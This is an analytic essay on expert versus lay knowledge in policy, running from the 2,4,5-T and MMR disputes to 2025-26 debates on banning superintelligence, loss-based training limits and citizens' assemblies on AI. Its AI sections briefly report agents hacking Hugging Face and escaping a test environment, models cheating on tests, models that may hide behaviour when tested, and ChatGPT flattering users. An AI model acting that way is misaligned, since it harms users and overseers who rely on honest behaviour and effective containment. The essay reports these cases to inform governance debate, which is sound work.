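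Collins and Evans again answer that such concerns belong to the political phase. Citizens may reject nuclear power for any reason they like, but whether a particular flask would leak in a crash remains a question for experts on flasks. Wynne does not dispute this, and writes that "of course" trained scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training. But he denies that the remaining concerns can all be left to politicians, because many are about science itself. People ask who controls the research, and whether scientists exaggerate what they can predict. A parliament cannot answer the second question without examining the scientists' work.

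Wynne also charges Collins and Evans with assuming that Parliament has already settled every question about nuclear power except its safety. Governments do often act as if this were true, but the theory does not require that assumption, because a decision can be reopened in the political phase at any time.

### Farm workers and 2,4,5-T

The dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T is a good test because both sides agree that officials treated the workers badly. British farm and forestry workers sprayed it on brambles and scrub. It contained traces of a very poisonous dioxin, and American forces had used it in Vietnam in the mixture called Agent Orange. In 1979 the American government suspended most uses after reports of miscarriages in Oregon. The British farm workers' union wanted a ban. The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides reviewed the evidence again and in 1980 still found no sound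 evidence that the weedkiller caused harm when people used it in the recommended way and for the recommended purposes.

The union replied that those conditions might exist in a laboratory but did not exist on farms. Alan Irwin, whose *Citizen Science* (1995) made the case well known among sociologists, treats the workers as having their own knowledge of how spraying is done in practice.

A little algebra shows what the committee had left out. Let *p* be the share of spraying that follows the directions, *r* the risk to a worker who follows them, and *R* the risk to one who does not. Then

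average risk = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*R*.

The committee's conclusion concerned the risk of spraying when the directions are followed. Suppose, hypothetically, that this risk is zero and that the risk when they are not followed is 1 in 1,000 a year. If 95% of spraying follows the directions, the average risk is 5 in 100,000. If only 40% does, it is 60 in 100,000, or twelve times as high. The committee could therefore have been completely right about spraying done as directed and still have badly underestimated the risk on farms. Toxicologists were best placed to estimate the risk when the directions are not followed, but the workers knew more about how often that happened.

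Officials ignored the people who sprayed 2,4,5-T, which Collins and Evans would call a case of missing expertise. Collins and colleagues argue that sociologists are indignant about this because the workers "could bring some real expertise to bear", and not just because they were underdogs. On this view, the committee should have invited experienced sprayers into the technical phase and worked out the risk again.

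Wynne would say that the committee answered the wrong question. Workers needed to know whether the weedkiller was safe as farms used it, but the committee told them whether it was safe when used as the label described. So far the two diagnoses lead to the same advice, because in this case expertise also improved the framing. Anyone who learns the true value of *p* will see that the question was wrong.

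The union and the committee disagreed about how much evidence should be enough for a ban. The union wanted the committee to decide on the balance of probabilities, as a civil court does, while the committee looked for firmer scientific evidence of harm. If *R* is uncertain, the stricter standard makes the government less likely to ban a harmless product and more likely to leave a harmful one on sale. The first mistake mainly hurts farmers and manufacturers, and the second mainly hurts workers and their families. Neither toxicology nor years of spraying can show which mistake is worse. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* recommends that governments examine four things when knowledge is uncertain: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. The dispute over proof concerns vulnerability and distribution, meaning who is exposed and who gains.

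Collins and Evans could accept all this and assign the standard of proof to the political phase. But the committee had already applied a standard when it wrote that there was no sound evidence, and a minister would have read that as a finding of fact. To keep the phases separate, the committee would have had to report how likely harm was and how confident it was in that estimate, then let ministers decide what likelihood of harm was too high.

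The choice of diagnosis affects what could end the dispute. If the problem was missing expertise, a survey of farms might settle the argument, and the union would lose if nearly all sprayers followed the directions. If the problem was the wrong question, the union could still argue that workers should not carry even a small risk for the sake of cheaper weed control when other methods exist. The diagnosis also affects whom to invite. Only people who spray are experts on spraying, but a worker's partner or a neighbour living downwind has as much right as any sprayer to say how much risk is acceptable.

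Neither diagnosis implies that the workers were right about everything. The union also collected reports of miscarriages and birth defects in members' families. The reports justified research, but, as with the parents' reports about MMR, only a comparison with unexposed families could show whether the weedkiller had caused the harm.

### Durant and the two ideas of democracy

The workers' mistakes matter because Wynne's critics often accuse him of romanticising the public. Durant (2008) made a subtle version of this charge in *Accounting for expertise*, arguing that researchers on public understanding of science had replaced one gap between experts and the public with another. They had stopped portraying lay people as ignorant and instead portrayed them as reflexive, or able to question their own assumptions, and experts as unable to do so.

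Wynne replied that he had proposed that people become less reflexive as they gain power, and had never meant that the two groups differ by nature. A scientist defending a government policy has little reason to question it in public, while a sheep farmer whose brother works at the nuclear plant has to weigh both sides. Wynne added that scientists doing research are often very self-critical, because they compete with one another and move between fields. His complaint was about science as an authority that governments cite.

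This answers Durant's charge, but the rule about power is less reliable than Wynne suggests. President Mbeki fits it, but Susan Ellenberg, the government statistician who saw merit in ACT UP's criticisms of AIDS trials, does not. Many parents who blamed MMR had no power and still did not question their belief, perhaps because having little power gives people reason to doubt the authorities but not themselves.

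Wynne also denied saying that the public knows better than scientists. He says that people know more than scientists think they do, and know some relevant things better than scientists do. When he wrote that every citizen is qualified to take part, he meant qualified to help decide what the issue is. His critics misread him on this point, and his position is more moderate than its reputation. But one footnote makes his sensible argument about committees harder to take seriously. In it he compares officials' refusal to recognise citizens' concerns with the denial of moral recognition in Nazi camps, though he says the refusal is not as deliberate, violent or total.

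In 2011 Durant argued that rival ideas of democracy underlay the dispute. He placed Collins and Evans near the liberal tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, in which citizens owe one another reasons that all could accept. He placed Wynne and Jasanoff nearer to a politics of identity, in which a decision can be unjust because it ignores how a group understands its own situation. Later writing from both sides fits this reading fairly well. Wynne cites philosophers who treat such conflicts as struggles for recognition. Collins and Evans write that too much science leads to technocracy and too little creates the conditions for populism, and they defend representative democracy against more direct forms.

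Under the first idea, a minister who shows the farm workers good evidence that 2,4,5-T is safe in actual use has treated them as equals. Under the second, showing them this evidence is not enough if their complaint was that employers and officials decide what they must breathe. No study of expertise could settle which idea is better. Brown reports in *Politicizing Science* a common complaint that scholars in the field have examined science far more closely than democracy. This may explain why the two sides took so long to notice the difference.

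However, both sides need to know what happens on farms and would want the committee to correct its estimate, so rival ideas of democracy do not explain the whole dispute.

### The post-truth dispute

The argument became more heated after Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth", which describes politics in which facts count for less than feelings, as its word of the year for 2016. Sergio Sismondo, the editor of *Social Studies of Science*, wrote in an editorial that his field bore no responsibility for post-truth politics. Sociologists of science often say that an accepted fact could have been otherwise, but Sismondo pointed out that they very rarely say it could *easily* have been otherwise. Making a different fact would have taken different equipment, effort and ways of checking. He also found the debate over the nature of expertise "oddly irrelevant" to the problem.

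Collins and colleagues answered that this rewrote the field's history. They argued that sociologists, by showing that political work helps to establish scientific truths, had encouraged calls to make science more democratic, and that populists could use the same argument. They added that effort does not distinguish science from post-truth politics, because a successful lie, such as Joseph Goebbels's propaganda, also takes a great deal of work. They concluded that sociologists should describe what sort of work science requires and why it deserves more trust.

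Sismondo replied that he saw little in common between his field and post-truth politics. The sociologist Michael Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to hold the field responsible for the way people manufacture controversies.

Collins and colleagues claim that the two sets of ideas resemble each other but leave open whether one caused the other. The evidence for causation is poor. Tobacco companies were casting doubt on medical research in the 1950s, two decades before sociologists began to explain accepted science in the same way they explained errors. Jasanoff and Simmet describe American industries accusing regulators of "bad science" from the late 1970s, and the industries' motive was money. The resemblance is easier to show. For example, the CDC's 2025 web page on vaccines and autism used a point that sociologists had long taught, that experiments never exclude every possibility. Sociologists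 did not teach that all the possibilities are therefore equally likely, but they had said little about why some deserve more belief than others.

Jasanoff and Simmet reject the word "post-truth" because it implies an earlier age in which truth guided politics. They also doubt that people have turned against experts, and cite a British poll of 2016 in which 85% wanted politicians to consult professionals and experts on difficult decisions. In their view, facts used in policy always carry values, beginning with the decision about which facts to collect. Liberals who answered Donald Trump's voters with more facts had failed to ask whether those facts addressed the voters' lives. Their own proposal is that governments should be ready to explain, for any public fact:

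- who made the claim, and on what authority
- whose questions or purposes it served
- what evidence supports it
- who could criticise it, and how opposing views could be heard
- how disagreements came to an end

These questions would have been useful in 1980. The second would have shown that the finding on 2,4,5-T did not answer the workers' question. Jasanoff and Simmet also mention the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which the British and American governments protected from proper criticism before the 2003 war.

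Jasanoff and Simmet are too hopeful when they suggest that disagreements will stop seeming intractable once people can raise such questions. For years the American vaccine committee met in public and published its evidence, but its opponents were not satisfied. Only one item on the list concerns evidence, and they do not say how much weight it should have. They write of "outright lies" from the White House, so they evidently think some claims are false whatever process produced them. Collins and colleagues are right to ask how one can tell which claims are false.

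The two sides are still arguing about MMR. Collins and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that colleagues "led by Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne" had found themselves supporting the parents, and had never reconsidered after measles returned. Their evidence is mainly their own experience of meetings. Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop record Wynne as saying that the parents were asking "relevant questions" which others unreasonably dismissed. That is weak evidence for the charge, because a question can be relevant even when the answer is no. Parents reasonably asked whether the vaccine could harm a small group of vulnerable children, and Danish researchers later tested that possibility.

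A recent talk by Jasanoff at Cambridge gives Collins and colleagues better evidence of a real disagreement. She said that expert institutions exercise authority that is political "in the very same way" as that of elected bodies. A vaccine committee does make political choices, for example about how rare a side effect must be before it recommends a vaccine, but an election cannot change how often the side effect occurs. Her statement applies much better to the committee's recommendation than to the research behind it.

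### Krick's criteria for trusting experience

Eva Krick, a political scientist at Mainz, wants grounds for refusing some claims to expertise, as Collins and Evans do, but she shares their critics' view that "expert" is a status other people grant. In *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens’ Insights and Non-Knowledge* (2025), she holds that every claim to expertise should meet the same four standards, though people can meet them in different ways. The knowledge should be relevant to the problem and not something that almost everybody knows. The person offering it should have specialised competence and be reasonably impartial.

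The table applies her standards to the farm workers' claim that nobody could follow the directions for 2,4,5-T, and to some parents' claim that MMR caused their children's autism.

| Standard | Farm workers | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Yes, the risk depends on it | Yes, as a reason to investigate |
| Not common knowledge | Yes | Yes, about their own child |
| Specialised competence | Yes, from years of spraying | No, watching one child cannot reveal the cause |
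| Impartial | Partly, since the union had members on many farms | No, campaign groups attracted parents who already suspected the vaccine |

Impartiality is the hardest standard for people who speak from experience to meet, because they are personally affected. Krick suggests that a group can come close to it by combining many points of view, so that individual biases partly cancel out. She adds that outsiders usually judge scientists by signs such as degrees and publications. Experience does not provide these signs, and she discusses two substitutes for them.

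One way to certify lay knowledge is through training. Some health services employ people who have been mentally ill to support patients and advise staff. Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim have courses for them, and a German programme called EX-IN awards certificates. Critics say the courses make individual experiences too uniform. Another way is to consult organisations, such as a cancer association or a neighbourhood group, that collect their members' experiences and have a public record that others can check. Krick accepts that both methods change the knowledge they are meant to certify and may exclude some views.

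Combining experiences removes bias only if the group is mixed to begin with. A union recruits sprayers whatever they think of a weedkiller, but a campaign against a vaccine recruits people who believe it did harm, so collecting more of their accounts doesn't reduce the bias. The long COVID survey had a milder form of this problem, since it drew heavily on support groups. An official who follows Krick should therefore ask how an organisation found its members as well as how many it has. Organisations can also misrepresent the people they speak for, as some AIDS activists admitted.

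Her criteria improve on Collins and Evans's test in one practical way, because an official using them knows what to look for when nobody has a certificate. They do not deal with Wynne's objection, because "relevant" means relevant to a particular problem, and somebody has to say what that problem is.

### Who sorts the questions

The familiar form of the technocracy charge fails because the theory lets elected politicians openly overrule even a strong expert consensus. The theory can also accommodate much of the argument about framing if citizens help to set the question and can revisit it during the technical work. Collins and Evans would concede little by allowing this, since they have always said that the two phases can overlap. Rip's objection stands, but it limits the theory's scope without refuting it.

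The harder objection concerns who decides that a question is technical. The standard of proof for 2,4,5-T looked like part of the science until the union challenged it. Whoever decides which questions are technical can remove one from public debate without answering it, and Wynne and Jasanoff fear this kind of power. Collins and Evans give sociologists of science a large part in these decisions, as "experts on expertise". But those sociologists have disagreed since 2003 about where the technical phase ends, and they show no sign of settling the dispute. Collins and Evans themselves hold that citizens have more to decide when experts are divided. By that rule, a committee that calls a question technical should have to defend its decision to non-experts.

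## The proposed ban on superintelligence and who knows what about it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. These conditions partly resemble Collins and Evans's two phases, in which experts judge the facts and citizens judge what to do, but people can again disagree about who decides whether a question is technical.

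### The statement and its status

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, among the early signatories. It also lists Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders and several actors. Many of the signatories have never built an AI system, so on Collins and Evans's theory they signed as citizens. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

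The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, use a stricter definition: AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at most tasks but was poor at a few would meet only the first definition. In September 2026 President Trump told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the public adopts this usage, people asked about banning superintelligence may think of the chatbot on their phone.

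The statement has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an international ban does not yet exist. Other campaigns have taken up the statement's demand. *Say No To Reckless AI*, an online petition, repeats both conditions almost word for word. Workers' organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI.

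Governments have not gone as far. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week at the United Nations in September 2026 when 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A week later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

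Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, now asks each country to pass more specific laws. Under his proposal, companies would need a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it, and executives would face criminal liability for significant harm. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Inspectors could look for this in a laboratory more easily than they could decide whether a system outperforms all humans.

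### How far the conditions match the two phases

The condition about scientific consensus gives scientists more power than the technical phase does. Collins and Evans let politicians overrule even a strong consensus if they do so openly. Under the statement, a country whose citizens wanted superintelligence could not have it until scientists agreed. Supporters can answer that adopting the ban would itself be a political decision, which a later parliament could reverse. They can add that if superintelligence might kill people everywhere, one country's voters have no right to accept that risk for everyone else.

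The condition also covers more than engineering. The signatories want agreement that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the petition's condition is agreement that it *can* be. Engineers may agree that a reactor can run safely and still doubt that a particular company will run it that way. AI researchers know a great deal about whether anyone can build a safe system, but they have no special authority on whether a company under pressure from rivals would take the necessary time.

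Wynne and Jasanoff would probably object to the word "safely". Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Two researchers could agree on 10% and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one cares more about the diseases that AI might cure. Scientists can reach a consensus on the size of a risk, but "safe" also includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. "Controllably" raises a similar difficulty. A system that perfectly obeyed one company or government would count as controllable, but many citizens would fear it for that reason.

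"Buy-in" suggests that the public's part is to approve a project that other people have designed. Jasanoff wants citizens to take part earlier, in deciding what problem the technology is supposed to solve. The actor Stephen Fry raised that question when he signed, saying that people can get the most from AI without superintelligence. He needs no technical knowledge to ask what superintelligence is for, though he would need some to show that lesser systems could provide the same benefits.

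The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95% counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people who wanted fast development under stricter rules or had no opinion. The poll is good evidence that developing superintelligence lacked strong public support in 2025, but weaker evidence of what people would think after hearing the arguments, which is one reason some reformers want citizens' assemblies on AI.

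### Dividing the decision into questions

"Should governments ban superintelligence?" combines several questions, and different people know about each. The table sorts the questions by Collins and Evans's types of science, from golem science, where specialists should eventually agree, to reflexive historical science, where the outcome depends partly on people's choices.

| Question | Type of science | Who has relevant experience | What lay people could add |
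|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build it? | Golem science | Researchers who train the largest models | Examples of ordinary tasks at which AI still fails |
| Could anyone control it? | Golem science for existing systems, historical science for the first superintelligence | Safety and security researchers, but only with existing systems | Reports of systems misbehaving |
| Would companies follow their own safeguards? | Reflexive historical science | Company staff, auditors and regulators | Judgements of a company's past conduct |
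| What would it do to work and daily life? | Reflexive historical science | Economists, and the people who do each job | Knowledge of what a job or a household involves |
| Who should decide? | None | Nobody in particular | A vote, on the same terms as everyone else |

Lay people can contribute least to the question of whether anyone can build superintelligence. Specialists can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training, but not which new abilities will come with that strength. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" soon and says he does not know what they will be. This uncertainty also affects plans for a ban. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They admit that nobody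 knows how large a run has to be before it becomes dangerous, so they chose a low limit to be cautious. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that people already use, took about four times that many operations to train.

Researchers disagree most about whether anyone could control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and want to stop progress until it is solved, potentially for decades. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses the uncertainty about alignment in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but wants only to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and would let other development continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it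 imperative to keep building smarter AI, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

All of these people take the danger seriously but disagree about what to do. Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the premise. They argued in 2025 that AI would spread through society over decades, like earlier technologies, and that trying to restrict it to a few trusted hands could make people less safe. Views also varied widely in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite. In 2023, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey is too old to show what researchers think in late 2026, but the statements published since then do not show a consensus either.

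Lay people are better placed to judge companies. Anyone can ask about an AI company what the Cumbrian farmers asked about government scientists, such as whether it admits its mistakes. The answers in 2026 are mixed. According to Aguirre, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI that summer. But OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment. Constantin (2026) reports the company's claim that it did this "at a real competitive cost" in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If so, a company can stop when it sees a reason to, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the cost.

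The farmers had dealt with Sellafield for thirty years and had relatives who worked there. Most people know AI companies only from the news and from using their products, so they have the same general ability to judge these companies that newspaper readers had when they dismissed cold fusion. The companies' employees and contractors are the ones with knowledge like the farmers', because they can see whether managers postpone a launch when a test goes badly. A government that wanted this knowledge would have to protect the people who report it.

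Workers have contributory expertise in their own jobs, so they can say a lot about the effects of AI that does part of a job. A teacher can notice that pupils who hand in better essays have stopped learning to plan them. This knowledge becomes less useful as AI becomes more capable. If AI could do every task in a job more cheaply than a person, it would hardly matter which tasks are hard to automate. People would need to know who would receive the income and what those without work would do all day. Workers' expertise in their jobs gives them no special knowledge of the answers to these questions, although they have a large stake in them.

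Nobody is an expert on who ought to decide. OpenAI's own leaders say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give most of the power to a council whose first members would be the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are there. They defend this as a realistic way to get a treaty that works. People in other countries would still face the risk and depend on two governments they did not elect.

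### The analogy with the sheep farmers

The farmers had a lifetime's experience of the fells, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. This weakens the comparison campaigners could make between the public today and the farmers in 1986, when scientists made a confident forecast and ignored the people who would live with the result. A person who uses a chatbot every day knows how that chatbot behaves, but has no practical knowledge of a system far more capable than any human.

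Specialists lack this experience too, since no one has ever controlled a superintelligence. AI researchers know existing models and have to predict how a different kind of system would behave, much as scientists who had studied caesium in clay soils had to predict what it would do in peat.

Those scientists could have collected and tested some peat. AI researchers can do something similar by studying each new model before anyone builds a stronger one, and OpenAI's proposal depends on this. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. The mistake in Cumbria was costly for the farmers, but the ministry discovered it within weeks and extended the ban.

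Nobody has experience of superintelligence, but that does not make everyone's opinion about it equally good, just as doubts about AZT did not make a lawyer's manuscript equal to the medical literature. Researchers who have watched models cheat on tests have seen something most people have not, and it may well matter for superintelligence. But their advantage is smaller than that of vaccine specialists, who can point to studies of hundreds of thousands of children. A minister should therefore give AI researchers' views more weight than other people's on whether anyone could control superintelligence, and be sceptical of any researcher who sounds certain.

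Part of the analogy still holds. The farmers knew the conditions in which official advice had to work, and nurses, drivers and parents know the conditions in which people use AI. For example, they can tell a developer that a safeguard will fail because nobody has time to read the warning, just as the farm workers told officials that nobody could follow the directions for 2,4,5-T.

### What users and workers have found in existing AI

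On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of the new version flattering them and praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In an account published the following week, the company explained why its checks had failed. The standard tests had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

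Users detected a fault that the measurements had missed, but they had also helped to cause it. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Added together, these ratings misled the company, but the same public gave it useful information by describing what was wrong. Giving lay people a bigger part in testing will not necessarily improve the result, because much depends on what the developer asks them to do.

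Developers have also invited the public to look for faults through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at the DEF CON hackers' conference in Las Vegas tested eight language models this way, producing over 17,000 conversations. A crowd tries approaches that a small team would not think of, and some of its members know languages or communities that the team does not. But people at a hackers' conference are not typical of the public. Each participant also had less than an hour, so the event was more likely to find quick tricks than harms that build up over months of use.

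Nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used Sepsis Watch, a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the program, reported in 2020 that it worked partly because the nurses had figured out for themselves when to telephone a busy doctor and how to present a risk score so that the doctor would act on it. A test of the program's predictions alone would have missed these skills, which affected whether patients got treatment in time.

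Matias and Price, who have evaluated AI in areas from policing to social media, argue that people with experience of a system can help make tests of it more scientifically sound as well as fairer. They identify five parts of an evaluation where the public can help: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. The flattery episode can illustrate all five.

- Equipoise, a term from medicine, means real uncertainty about which of two options is better. The users' complaints created doubt about an update that OpenAI had thought an improvement.
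- Explanation concerns why something happens. Users could describe the kinds of conversation that set off the flattery.
- Measurement concerns what to count. A user's approval of an answer is a poor measure of whether the answer is honest.
- Inference concerns what the data support. People who like a model for a few days may not like it, or benefit from it, after a year.
- Interpretation concerns what a result means. Flattery is merely irritating in a chat about a poem and may be dangerous in one about stopping a medicine.

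This would carry over to superintelligence only to the extent that people could still see what was wrong. Users recognised the flattery because they knew their ideas were not that good. They would have no such standard for judging a system that gave better advice than any human could. Pachocki expects models to become increasingly aware of when someone is testing them. Ordinary users might then see behaviour that a model hides in the laboratory, which would make their reports more valuable for a time. But a system able to deceive its developers could presumably deceive its users too.

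OpenAI could also withdraw its update within days. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were irreversible, reports from users would arrive too late. Public testing is therefore most useful for earlier systems, where it can show whether companies find faults in time and respond to the people who report them.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to decide when developers should stop and check their systems. Developers first train a language model to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is

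loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower loss means better prediction, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

Pachocki suggests "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does. He expects important new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for such limits.

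Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −1,000 for each. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.77, and if the other divides it into 1,700, its loss is 0.59. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Researchers can remove this difference by dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on a text that none of the models had seen in training.

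Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and raised three objections. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on his article, his main evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models by loss and by a combined capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

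| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because developers train a model in two stages and loss measures only the first. In the second, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems and writing working code. Much of the capability of o1 and o3 comes from this stage. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model could do far more.

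Kaplan also objects that a company could cheat by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. It could then stay under the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

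The argument about the measure is mostly for specialists, who have to judge how much reinforcement learning adds, how easily a company could manipulate its loss, and whether Toby Ord, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, is right to suspect that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of its graph. A layperson can notice that each company has an interest in the answer. If developers counted loss per token, for instance, Anthropic would reach a limit sooner than OpenAI. That interest is a reason to have somebody else check the figures, but Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is a good argument regardless of who makes it.

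Even a perfect measure would leave the most important choices open. Constantin points out that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Specialists could estimate that a model at a certain level has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping human control, but they could not show that this is low enough. The same applies to the rule that developers must show "enough" safeguards before they pass a limit. If a committee of researchers decided what counts as enough, it would be making a political choice as part of a technical finding, as the British pesticide committee did with its standard of proof.

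The two companies also agree that development should be paced rather than prohibited, which supporters of the ban dispute. Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing limits that companies may pass once their methods of monitoring improve. Under the 2025 statement, better monitoring would not be enough, because the public would also have to want superintelligence. A government that asked only which measure to use would already have chosen pacing over prohibition, and neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has more right than anyone else to make that choice.

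## Citizens' assemblies on AI

A general election could decide whether to pace or prohibit superintelligence, but people vote on many issues at once, and most have little time to study this one. Polls are quicker, but *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier 2026) notes that they give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Some reformers therefore want citizens' assemblies on AI, in which people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

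### How an assembly works

The organisers of a citizens' assembly start with a question, or at least a topic. They write to a large random sample of people and, from those who volunteer, draw a group that roughly matches the population in age, sex, education and other traits. Members usually meet over several days or weekends. Experts present evidence and answer their questions. The members then talk in small groups, with facilitators who stop anyone from dominating, and the whole assembly votes on recommendations. A citizens' jury works in much the same way with fewer people.

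Organisers can steer the result at nearly every step, often without meaning to. If they ask how a country should benefit from AI, they assume it should have more AI. By choosing the experts, they largely choose which options members hear about. They can also influence what members imagine. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents that considered an AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages. No such system existed, so the organisers used speculative fiction and AI tools to help the jurors picture one. This makes an unfamiliar technology easier to discuss, but whoever writes the story decides how well the imagined system works.

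Organisers often write the final report too. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026), which followed a one-day event with 99 people from different sectors, calls for a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The university states that the report's recommendations are not a verbatim record of what participants produced.

### Citizens who have not taken sides

Evans and Plows (2007), in *Listening Without Prejudice?*, argue for listening to people who have no special knowledge of a subject and no commitment to either side. By contrast, the case for listening to the Cumbrian farmers or the AIDS activists was that they knew something useful.

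In a related working paper, *Discriminating Citizens*, Evans and Plows quote campaigners against a genetics centre in Newcastle who at first felt they had no right to speak because they were not experts. The campaigners divided up the subject, wrote essays for one another and met disabled activists who had already protested against the centre. Evans and Plows think such people become experts of a kind and belong in the technical phase. But like geneticists, they have also acquired settled values along with their knowledge, so they cannot stand in for people who are still undecided.

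Evans and Plows draw on GM Nation?, a debate about genetically modified crops that the British government sponsored in 2003. Most of the about 670 public meetings attracted people who already had strong views. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match the population and put them in ten discussion groups, where views differed from those at the public meetings. A minister who listened only to the public meetings would have misjudged public opinion, although 77 people are too few to measure it precisely.

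For the political phase, Evans and Plows therefore prefer a jury whose members start from "open-minded neutrality, if not actual ignorance". Jurors already have the ordinary ability to judge whom to trust, and several days of questioning witnesses should make them better at judging those particular witnesses. Evans and Plows do not expect them to acquire interactional expertise.

Collins's second physics test gives some reason to doubt this, since the two markers with no background in the subject could not pick out the specialists. But the markers saw only written answers, while jurors can ask a follow-up question when an answer is evasive and can hear one expert criticise another.

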